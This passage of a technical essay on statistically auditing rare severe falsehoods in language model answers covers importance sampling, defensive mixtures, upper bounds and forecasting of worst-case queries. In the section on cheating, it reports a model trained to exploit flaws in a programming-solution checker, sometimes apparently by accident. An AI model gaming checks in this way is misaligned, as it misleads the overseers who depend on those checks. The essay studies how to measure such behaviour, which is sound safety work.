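Var(R̂) = (1/n) · [A + B/m].

A is the variance of θ(x) across queries, and B is the average variance of a single answer's contribution for a fixed query. If the auditor oversamples risky queries, the query weights enter both parts. Drawing more answers per query reduces only the second part, as does using an error-prone copy, which makes B smaller. Only more queries, or better-chosen ones, can reduce the first part.

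Suppose 1 query in 100 has a 2.5% chance of drawing a severe falsehood and the rest have none, so the overall rate is 1 in 4,000. Then A is 0.0000062 and B is 0.00024, and removing B entirely would make each query about 40 times as informative. In general, the largest possible improvement factor from removing B is about 1 divided by the average θ of the queries that produce falsehoods, weighted by how often each produces one. If those queries fail every time, the factor is 1, which means no improvement.

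In the two-group audit, the benefit of using an error-prone copy depends on how risk is spread across the unflagged queries. Suppose each one has the same 1 in 20,000 risk of drawing a severe falsehood, and each of the copy's answers to them is as informative as 15 ordinary answers. The auditor should then give flagged queries 53% of the checks instead of 22%. Each check becomes as informative as 17 random ones, up from 3.1, and the relative standard error falls from 36% to 15%. But if 1 unflagged query in 20,000 always draws a severe falsehood and the others never do, using the copy still leaves each check only as informative as 3.1 random ones.

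Using a copy also changes which queries the auditor should favour. For ordinary answers, the square-root rule makes the best proposal proportional to p(x)√θ(x). For answers from a copy, Yang and colleagues' formula replaces θ(x) under the root with θ(x)²(1 + χ²)/r. If r and χ² are the same for every query, the auditor should therefore sample in proportion to risk, p(x)θ(x).

How many answers to check for each query also depends on costs. If a new query costs no more than another answer to an old one, one answer per query is best. But a doctor who has spent twenty minutes establishing the right dose can check further answers to the same question quickly. If preparing a query costs c and checking an answer costs t, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest at

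m = √(Bc/(At)),

or one answer if the formula gives less. For the population in which 1 query in 100 is dangerous, with preparation costing as much as four checks, m is about 13. The table shows the relative standard error for a budget equal to the cost of 10,000 checks.

| Answers per query | Preparation is free | Preparation costs four checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% (10,000 queries) | 141% (2,000 queries) |
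| 13 | 72% (769 queries) | 82% (588 queries) |
| 100 | 117% (100 queries) | 120% (96 queries) |

Checking 13 answers per query improves precision a lot if preparing queries takes time or money, and reduces it only a little if it doesn't. At 100 answers per query, the auditor examines so few queries that the sample will probably contain at most one dangerous query.

The auditor doesn't know A and B beforehand, but can learn about them with little extra sampling by asking the model again whenever a query draws a severe falsehood. Suppose the auditor finds 50 severe falsehoods and collects ten more answers to each of those queries. If about 12 of the 500 new answers are severe falsehoods, the average θ for these queries is about 2.5%, and the ceiling is about 40. If nearly all 500 are, the model has probably learned something false, and the auditor should spend the remaining budget on new queries.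 If the first sample was skewed, the auditor should weight each of the 50 original falsehoods by its importance weight when computing that average. The repeated answers shouldn't count toward the estimated rate, because the auditor chose those queries after seeing how the model had answered them.

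## What happens when severe errors lie where nobody looked?

An audit can miss severe falsehoods because its sampling scheme gives the queries that produce them no chance of selection, or too small a chance. A larger sample helps only in the second case.

### No chance of selection

Let U be the set of queries that can't enter the sample. Over repeated audits, the plain estimate then averages

E[R̂] = R − Σ p(x) θ(x), with the sum running over the queries in U.

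The missing term doesn't depend on the number of checks. In the two-group audit, checking only flagged queries gives an average estimate of 0.02%, but the true rate is 0.0249%. Increasing the number of checks a hundredfold, to a million, would narrow the 95% interval to between 0.0196% and 0.0204%, which excludes the true rate.

The weights can reveal this mistake. Xu (2026) proves in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* that if a program trained to sample from a given distribution covers only part of it, the program's average weight estimates the share it covers. In the audit of flagged queries alone, every weight is 0.02, so 98% of traffic had no chance of selection. This check requires exact weights, because dividing them by their sum makes their average the same whatever the sample left out. It also can't detect queries missing from the log, such as the conversations with attached files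 that OpenAI's replay excluded.

### A small chance of selection

Now suppose unflagged queries fail at 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, and nothing else changes. The true rate becomes 0.0396%, and about half of all severe falsehoods are unflagged. If the auditor splits the 10,000 checks evenly, the 5,000 unflagged answers contain one severe falsehood on average. The table shows what the auditor reports after finding the expected 50 flagged errors.

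| Unflagged errors found | Share of audits | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Apparent relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.020% | 0.0145% to 0.0255% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.040% | 0.001% to 0.078% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.059% | 0.005% to 0.114% | 47% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.079% | 0.012% to 0.146% | 43% |

In the first row, the estimate is half the true rate of 0.0396%, and the whole interval lies well below that rate. The interval would reach it only if the flagged answers contained at least 82 errors instead of about 50, which practically never happens. The interval is narrow because the usual formula estimates the scatter in each group from the errors found there. The auditor found none in the unflagged group, so that group adds nothing to the interval's width. The true standard error is 0.0198 percentage points, seven times what the auditor reports.

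When the unflagged rate is 1 in 20,000, 78% of audits also find no unflagged errors. Finding none therefore favours the safer population by only about two to one, although the two populations' overall rates differ by 60%.

Sampling unflagged queries more thinly, for example by giving flagged queries 99% of the checks, makes low estimates more common and high ones more extreme. More checks solve this problem. With a million checks, split evenly between flagged and unflagged queries, the relative standard error falls to 5%.

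### Why the diagnostics look healthy

Diagnostics such as the estimated standard error and the effective sample size are calculated from the points that the auditor happened to draw. In the table, the audits that look most precise are the ones that are wrong. The same reversal appears in the effective sample size for the errors alone. With 50 flagged errors and no unflagged ones, all the weights are equal and the effective number of errors is 50. In the audit with one unflagged error, the estimate is exactly right but the effective number of errors is only 4.

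Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, use a different diagnostic to catch dangerously large weights. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights and report its shape parameter. If the parameter is below 0.5, the estimate converges quickly as the sample grows, but if it is above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical. In the two-group audit with an even split, the fit would use the 300 largest of the 10,000 weights, which are all 1.96, so there is no long tail to detect. Yao and colleagues warn that the shape parameter describes only the region the sample covers, and can be zero even when the sample misses an entire cluster of the target distribution.

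Xu gives an extreme example of how the effective sample size can be high even when a sampler misses most of the target. The target had eight separate clusters, and the sampler reproduced one of them almost perfectly. It missed 87% of the target, but its effective sample size was about 99% of the number of draws because the weights within that cluster were nearly equal. Trained samplers that covered two of the eight clusters had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% of the number of draws while missing 78% to 87% of the target.

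Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn of the same danger in safety tests of self-driving cars. A simple case, modelled on one in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), an earlier version of that work, shows how large the error can be. Suppose a system fails if a measurement that follows a standard bell curve rises above 4 or falls below −3, and the tester knows only about the upper limit. The tester centres the proposal on 4, makes 10,000 draws and estimates a failure rate of about 1 in 32,000, with an apparent relative error of 2%. The true rate is about 1 in 720, or 44 times as high. The estimate is unbiased, because the proposal can produce values below −3, but it does so only about once in 800 billion draws, and each such draw would have a weight of at least 480 million.

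Missing a region does not always matter this much. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example in which the estimate is almost certain to be about 46% too low, and argues that this error may be acceptable because the estimate has the right order of magnitude. The shortfall in the first row of the table is about the same size, which might be tolerable in a rough survey of risks but not in an audit that compares two models or applies a pass mark.

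An estimate that stays the same as the sample grows is also weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. When unflagged queries fail at a rate of 2 in 10,000, an auditor who has found no unflagged error halfway through has a 61% chance of still having found none at the end. Xu tested a similar stability check on 60 searches for missing clusters, comparing each search with one that used a quarter of the effort. Sixteen searches passed, and 15 of those gave accurate estimates. In the other, the long and short searches both found the same four of eight clusters, and the estimate of the missing share was off by 29 percentage points.

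Xu also proves that no method can certify that nothing is missing by examining finitely many points of its own choosing. Another distribution could look the same at all of those points and have nearly all of its probability elsewhere. Random draws from the whole population can at least bound the missing share with a stated probability.

### Rare outputs with known probabilities

To measure the error in such estimates for language models, researchers need cases where they can find the true rate by brute force. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created such cases with three tiny models of one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs from eight sources, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. The rare event was an input for which a particular token was the model's most probable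 next token.

They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source to measure the true probabilities, then selected up to 256 target tokens per source with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,500 model calls, so plain random sampling would miss nearly all the targets.

Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) samples input tokens more often if they push the model toward the target, and treats each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that trigger the target only in combination.

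The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs, so they don't need an input that triggers the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the model's final internal state on each of the 65,500 inputs and splits it into two parts. It pairs every first part with every second part and calculates what share of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the target. This assumes the two parts are independent. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

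Wu and Hilton graded each estimate with the loss

R/R̂ − ln(R/R̂) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate costs 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight sources.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
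| QLD (extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD (extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both forms of importance sampling beat both forms of extrapolation at every model size. But the methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which makes this loss infinite. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve, aR̂ᶜ + b, where b turns a zero into a small positive number. They chose the constants using the true probabilities of the other targets. An auditor has no true probabilities to fit, so could not correct a zero estimate this way.

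Wu and Hilton also describe a model on which importance sampling would fail completely. The model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. No feasible search could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

### Searches that return zero

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the fitted curve. For the rarest targets, both importance-sampling methods often found no input that triggered the target, so they returned an estimate of zero.

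To grade such estimates, they designed a scoring rule that stays finite at zero. If R is the true probability, the loss is

B = ∫ (t − R)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from R to R̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the rule penalises underestimates. At α = 1.5, underestimates and overestimates by the same factor give about the same loss. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the rule is identical to Wu and Hilton's loss. Parulekar and Liu multiply B by R^(α − 2) so that a given relative error gives about the same loss however rare the event is. With α = 1.5 and their choice of ε, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. An estimate of zero for an event with a probability of 1 in 10 million gives a loss of about 330.

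They also propose a new method, *Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (GA-AMLS), which searches among the model's internal states instead of its inputs. It starts with 2,000 states from ordinary inputs and keeps the 40% in which the target comes closest to scoring highest. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats the process until the target scores highest. Each full round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.4, so a 1-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds.

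| Average loss for one, two and four layers | Errors in both directions cost the same (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |

Importance sampling drops from first place to last. The size of its losses depends heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. QLD also benefited from a bug fix. GA-AMLS does best when overestimates and underestimates carry the same penalty, although its lead over QLD on the two-layer model is negligible. QLD does best when underestimates carry the larger penalty, because it tends to estimate too high. Overestimating may be preferable to underestimating in a safety audit.

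The true probabilities are uncertain too. A target with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded targets with fewer than 20 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5.

GA-AMLS can also produce severe underestimates without warning. Its random moves follow a fitted curve for how common each internal state is. In a test on hexadecimal strings, 11 of 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low when that curve was a bell curve, compared with one when the curve had heavier tails. The standard diagnostics for the random moves looked normal even in runs with badly low estimates. Repeating the runs didn't expose the problem either, because five repeats for the same target typically agreed to within about 25%, while the errors for different targets varied by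 factors of five to more than a thousand.

### Cheating that the proposal didn't anticipate

All of these tests concern single tokens. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried importance sampling on whole answers to programming problems. The rare event was cheating, in which the model exploits a flaw in the program that checks its solution. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on examples of cheating. At several points during training, they compared importance-sampling estimates of the cheating rate with direct counts.

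For the proposal distribution, they trained a second copy of the model to cheat and had it write out its reasoning. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the model under test, let it finish the answer, and weighted the result by the probability of those opening words under each model.

After 15 training steps, the direct count was 0.45% and the estimate was about 90,000 times too low. After 44 steps, the estimate was too low by a factor of five or six. After 76 steps, the estimate was 140%, which is impossible for a rate and four times the direct count. EleutherAI notes that the formula is unbiased, but says that in practice it nearly always gives an underestimate.

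The early estimates failed because the proposal mostly produced the wrong kind of cheating. The second copy's reasoning generally stated a plan to exploit the flaw, but in 35 of the 56 real cases after 15 steps, the reasoning contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The model had apparently started cheating by accident while trying to solve the problem. The proposal could in principle have produced reasoning that began without a plan to cheat, but it rarely did. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. It correctly predicted which kinds of cheating would become common, though EleutherAI considers that test unrealistically easy.

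### Why falsehoods may survive in the gaps

An auditor of falsehoods could easily make a similar mistake by oversampling known kinds of error, such as false citations and wrong doses, because developers train their models to avoid those same errors.

Fixing errors on flagged queries can make oversampling less efficient even if the remaining errors stay where they are. Suppose a developer removes 90% of the severe falsehoods on flagged queries in the original two-group audit and none of those on unflagged queries. The overall rate falls from 0.0249% to 0.0069%, and the share of severe falsehoods that are unflagged rises from 20% to 71%. By the 1/m limit, each check under oversampling is now worth at most about 1.4 random ones, down from 5. Under the even split, each check is worth 0.7 random ones, down from 2.4.

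Most audits of the improved model would still find no unflagged error and would report a rate of about 0.002%, less than a third of the true rate. An auditor who compared this with a typical estimate of 0.02% for the old model would conclude that the rate had fallen by 90%, when it had actually fallen by 72%.

Training may also push errors into new places, but this is only a conjecture. Nobody appears to have tracked where severe falsehoods occur in ordinary traffic from one model to the next. Wu and Hilton offer some indirect support, noting that training a model on failures found by one search method generally gives weak protection against other methods. Training could instead reduce errors of every kind, in which case the unflagged share wouldn't rise.

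The evidence is better for one gap, which arises when the auditor uses disagreement between repeated answers as the risk score. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five sets of exam questions, with reasoning turned on and off. On average, reasoning made the share of questions that the models mostly got wrong 2.7 times smaller. But in all ten comparisons, it also raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. For the smaller model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, that chance rose from 60% to 75%. The chance also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to questions that the model repeatedly got wrong in both modes, so the increase was not only because the questions still missed with reasoning were the hardest ones.

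*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines the extreme case of a model giving the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and also when it always chooses its most probable next token. According to Althoubi, the study found that such errors do not become rarer in larger models and sometimes become more common. It also tested whether semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, could detect errors. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the measure scored 0.88 on errors where the answers varied and 0.46 on errors where they all agreed. An auditor who sampled by this measure would tend to check the consistent errors slightly less often than correct answers.

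## How can an auditor limit and bound what the oversample missed?

Any risk score will miss some kinds of severe falsehood, so an auditor needs safeguards that still work when the score is wrong. Random draws, minimum sampling rates and additional proposal distributions limit how much a bad score can reduce precision. They don't show how many errors remain among the queries scored as safe, so the auditor also has to calculate a separate upper limit on that number.

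### Keeping some of the draws random

A defensive mixture takes a share α of its draws from the target distribution p and the rest from a risk-based proposal q₀:

q(x) = αp(x) + (1 − α)q₀(x).

The second term can't be negative, so q(x) is at least αp(x), and every weight satisfies

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) ≤ 1/α.

The cap on the weights also caps the variance. The sum in the variance formula becomes

Σ p²θ/q = Σ w pθ ≤ (1/α) Σ pθ = R/α.

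For a random sample, the sum is R. When errors are rare, the variance is therefore at most about 1/α times that of a random sample of the same size. With α = 0.1, 10,000 checks always give an estimate at least about as precise as 1,000 random checks would, which is the number the auditor would have left after discarding every draw from q₀.

The table applies this to the overconfident auditor who wanted to spend 99% of the budget on flagged queries in the two-group audit.

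| Share of random draws (α) | Checks on flagged queries | Weight of an unflagged error | Equivalent random checks | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 98 | 500 | none |
| 10% | 8,930 | 9.2 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 6,990 | 3.3 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 5,050 | 2.0 | 24,000 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 2,140 | 1.2 | 31,000 | 8,000 |

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, generally uses an α between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for harder problems. The two-group audit needs a larger α because a fifth of its severe falsehoods are unflagged. Its best split amounts to about 80% random draws plus extra draws from flagged queries.

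Hesterberg also recommends taking exactly αn draws from the target instead of leaving the number to chance. Each draw's weight should use its probability under the whole mixture, regardless of which component produced it.

Including random draws makes sampling much less efficient only when the score is very good at predicting failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* tests three language models on school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and learns which values make a model fail. On one problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the same number. Sampling by the learned proposal on that problem needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling with 10% random draws, and 83 times fewer with 50%. On most other problems, the share of random draws made little difference, and on one, a larger share was better. These savings may be optimistic because they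 include only settings whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended, which an auditor couldn't check.

Some guarantees also require a cap on the weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a paper on control systems, derives a limit on a rare failure probability that holds for a finite sample. The derivation needs a known maximum weight, so the paper uses a defensive mixture to cap the weights. Without a cap, a single failure that the sample missed could have changed the estimate by any amount.

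A floor on inclusion probabilities gives the same protection when the auditor samples from a log. If every query has at least α times the chance of selection it would have in a random sample, no weight can exceed 1/α. The floor uses slightly fewer draws than a mixture because it raises only the chances that are too low. It has to apply to each query separately, because a floor on the unflagged group's total share would still let a detailed score push the chances of some queries in that group close to zero.

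### Proposals from several teams

Random draws limit the harm from a bad score but are an inefficient way to find missed errors. A second score, built by people who haven't seen the first, may help find some of those errors.

Suppose three teams build proposals, one each for medical questions, obscure facts and false premises. The auditor gives each proposal a quarter of the draws and takes the last quarter at random from user queries. The medical proposal draws one query 40 times as often as users ask it, and the other two each draw it 0.1 times as often as users ask it. The mixture then draws the query (40 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1)/4, or 10.3, times as often as users ask it, so its weight is 1/10.3, or about 0.1. If the teams weighted their samples separately, the query would have a weight of 10 whenever one of the other two teams drew it.

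If q mixes J proposals in equal shares, it is at least 1/J times each one. By the same argument as before, the variance is at most J times that of the best single proposal, plus (J − 1)R²/n. This bound holds even if the auditor doesn't know which proposal is best. With four proposals and 10,000 checks, the extra term alone would give a relative error of only 1.7%.

Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, remove the extra term by using the proposals themselves as control variates. The average of qⱼ(x)/q(x) over draws from the mixture is exactly 1, so any departure from 1 in the sample is sampling error that the auditor can correct for. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, restate the resulting guarantee. If proposal j gets a share αⱼ of the draws and has variance σⱼ² per draw, then with the best coefficients

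Var(R̂) ≤ (1/n) · min σⱼ²/αⱼ, taking the smallest value over all the proposals.

In other words, adding bad proposals can't make the estimate worse than using only the draws from the best one.

Splitting the draws equally among proposals wastes checks if there are many proposals and only a few are useful. He and Owen use a pilot sample to choose better shares, and prove that keeping a minimum share for every proposal increases the variance only slightly. With five proposals and at least 1% of the draws for each, the variance is at most about 4% higher than with the best unrestricted shares.

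Hesterberg's study of a power company's oil stocks shows how much separate proposals can help. The company had about a 0.3% chance of running out of oil in a winter. One design simulated half of its winters under ordinary conditions and the other half with higher demand and lower supply, which made each simulation as informative as 12 ordinary ones. Another design used a separate proposal for each combination of months that could cause a shortage, which made each simulation as informative as 55 ordinary ones.

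Hesterberg could list every combination of months, but nobody can list every way a model could state a severe falsehood. The benefit of a second score therefore depends on how many of the first score's misses it catches. Suppose a second score in the two-group audit doubles the flagged share to 4% of queries. If it catches 80% of the severe falsehoods that the first score missed, the gain from the best split rises from 3.1 to about 6.6. If it catches only a quarter of them, the gain stays at about 3.2, because the extra flagged queries use up checks. Scores built by teams that learn from the same published failures will probably have many of the same gaps.

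### Trimming large weights

An auditor whose sample already contains very large weights may be tempted to *trim* them, counting any weight above a cap T as T. This makes the estimate steadier but lowers it on average to

R − Σ p(x) θ(x) [1 − T/w(x)], with the sum running over the queries whose weight exceeds T.

Suppose the auditor who gave flagged queries 99% of the checks trims the unflagged weight from 98 to 10. The average estimate falls from 0.0249% to 0.0205%, which is 18% too low. The typical error, including this bias, falls from 278% of the true rate to 34%. That is slightly better than the 36% from the best unbiased split, so trimming would seem justified.

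However, the trimmed estimate hardly depends on the error rate among unflagged queries. If that rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, the true overall rate rises by 59%, but the average trimmed estimate rises by only 7%, to 0.022%, which is 44% too low. Trimming works well in the original example only because the unflagged rate is low, and the auditor can't assume that.

Trimming may suit a daily series that only needs to show trends in known kinds of error. In a safety audit, preventing large weights with random draws or a floor on sampling probabilities is better than trimming them. An auditor who trims should also publish the untrimmed estimate.

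### An upper limit for unflagged queries

When the sample contains no unflagged errors, the weighted estimate treats the unflagged error rate as zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites warnings from medicine and reliability engineering against this kind of inference. Researchers in those fields recommend reporting an upper limit for complications or failures that nobody has seen yet.

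By the rule of three, finding no errors in 5,000 unflagged answers is still consistent with an error rate as high as 6 in 10,000 among them. Unflagged queries are 98% of the population, so they could contribute up to 0.059 percentage points to the overall rate. Adding the 0.02% from flagged queries gives an upper limit of about 0.079%, nearly four times the point estimate, while the standard interval for the same audit has an upper limit of 0.0255%.

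The 0.079% figure is based on treating the flagged estimate as exact. A more conservative limit allows a 2.5% chance that each group's upper bound is too low. The flagged queries could then contribute up to 0.026% and the unflagged ones up to 0.072%, for a total of about 0.099%.

The limit gets looser as the auditor devotes more of the sample to flagged queries. The table assumes that the auditor finds no errors among the unflagged queries and estimates that flagged queries contribute 0.02% to the overall error rate.

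| Share of checks on flagged queries | Unflagged checks | Upper limit, unflagged rate | Upper limit, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 7,800 | 0.038% | 0.058% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.060% | 0.079% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.17% |
| 99% | 100 | 2.9% | 2.9% |

A plain random sample does about as well. With 10,000 random checks, the auditor would probably find two or three severe falsehoods, and the 95% upper limit would be 0.063% or 0.078%. The even split gives a considerably more precise estimate than a random sample, but its upper limit is no lower.

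To show that the rate of severe falsehoods among unflagged answers is at most 1 in 20,000, the auditor needs about 60,000 clean checks, six times the whole budget. But if the true rate is exactly 1 in 20,000, the auditor should expect three severe falsehoods in 60,000 answers and has only a 5% chance of finding none. For an 80% chance of a clean result, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 270,000. These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge catches only 80% of severe falsehoods, the same limit requires 75,000 clean checks.

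*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of clean checks needed. The method uses mathematical analysis to determine how an ordinary computer program behaves on part of its input, then samples only from the rest. If the rest makes up a share w of the input, the number of test runs needed falls by a factor of 1/w. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs normally takes about three billion clean runs, but only about 30 million if w is 1%.

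In the two-group audit, an auditor could hope to settle only the flagged queries by checking heavily. That leaves w = 0.98, so even knowing everything about the flagged queries would reduce the number of checks by only about 2%. Oversampling makes an estimate more precise where the score is good, but it does little to reduce the number of checks needed for a guarantee about the low-score region.

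The auditor could get the same guarantee with far fewer checks by ruling out severe falsehoods for most of the population. For example, requests to shorten a user's own text or suggest names for a cat may almost never produce one. If such requests made up 90% of the unflagged queries, the auditor would need only about 6,000 clean checks of the remaining tenth to put the same limit on that tenth's contribution to the overall rate. But nobody can prove this about a language model as one can about a simple program, so the guarantee would rest on the auditor's judgement, which could be wrong if, for instance, a summary of a user's medical letter misstated a dose.

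### Forecasting the worst queries

Extrapolation gives some information about queries too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst queries will be after release.

They start by estimating each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. This is θ(x) in the notation used here. They convert each probability to a score,

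ψ = −log(−log θ),

and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line that relates a score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it. The score that one query in n exceeds satisfies

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b come from the fit. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. The line rests on a result from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums, which implies that the upper tails of many distributions become nearly straight on this scale.

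Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a severe falsehood, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 100 chance. As powers of 10, those risks are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. This gives a forecast risk of about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

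Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. They mostly measured the probability that the model would output one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

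Some forecasts were far off, so the average error was a factor of about 50. The method was better at predicting the share of queries that would exceed a given risk, where it was typically off by a factor of six or seven. Both errors are too large for comparing two models, but a developer could still use the forecast as a warning that a fault absent from testing will probably appear in use.

Falsehoods would be harder to forecast because the method needs a probability for every query, and a severe falsehood can usually be worded in too many ways to calculate one from token probabilities. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling. They collected 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. This requires at least a million answers, and a keyword search can't establish whether a dose is wrong.

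The forecast also assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses how the forecast fails when they don't, and divides its error into three main parts.

- Random error usually makes the forecast too high. The highest of 1,000 test scores is on average rarer than the one-in-1,001 position that the method gives it, so the fitted line tends to rise too fast.
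- Curvature can push the forecast either way, depending on whether the tail of the scores bends above or below a straight line.
- A rare group of high-risk queries makes the forecast too low if the test contains none of them.

Auditors can't rely on the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real prompts that WildChat's creators had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about one-sixtieth of the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

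An auditor of falsehoods faces the same risk. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous group that the score doesn't recognise, a test of 1,000 random queries has about a 90% chance of including none of that group. The test's scores then carry little information about the group, and no forecasting method that uses only those scores can make up for that. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two query populations can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases at a large enough scale, which is a reason for caution about forecasts from old logs.

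Schwarzer and Niekum's own solution is to fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the forecast line. This reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold in an artificial password-guarding task and about threefold on the toxic prompts. Outside auditors can't fine-tune the model this way. Schwarzer and Niekum also acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of actual risk.

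A test in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gave better results, but it was easier. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the risk of 7,725 harmful requests. From a random 30% of the requests, they accurately predicted the chance of encountering a request above a given risk in the other 70%. The requests were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, so nearly every original had rewordings in both parts, and the 70% contained almost no new kinds of request. The 70% was also little more than twice the size of the 30% used to predict it.

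### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints and incident reports can reveal failures that a sample from an old log can't contain, such as errors in a feature the company added after recording the log. One credible report is enough to show that a kind of query needs checking.

Suppose complaints about the model in the two-group audit point to questions that ask it to convert a child's dose between units. These questions are 0.1% of all queries, and the rule didn't flag them. The auditor makes them a separate group, draws a new random sample of 1,000 from it, and finds 20 severe falsehoods. The group's error rate is therefore about 2%, which adds 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate, or two-fifths of the unflagged queries' total contribution. With the best split of checks across the three groups, each check provides as much information as 4.5 random ones, up from 3.1 with two groups.

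The auditor calculates the rate from the new sample only, excluding the answers that prompted the complaints. The auditor should define the group before drawing the sample, because setting its boundaries around errors already found in the sample would make the group look more dangerous than it is.

Comparing two sources of reports doesn't produce a rate either. Suppose users report 40 errors, doctors report 30, and 12 errors appear in both lists. The method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping would put the total at 40 × 30/12, or 100. This assumes that the lists are independent and that every error has a similar chance of appearing in them, but a falsehood that both the user and the doctor believed has no chance of appearing in either.

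Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would make outdated test queries less of a problem, and the auditor could sample next where those probabilities suddenly rise. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence than a clean sample and sets no upper limit on the error rate, because nobody knows how many answers people checked.
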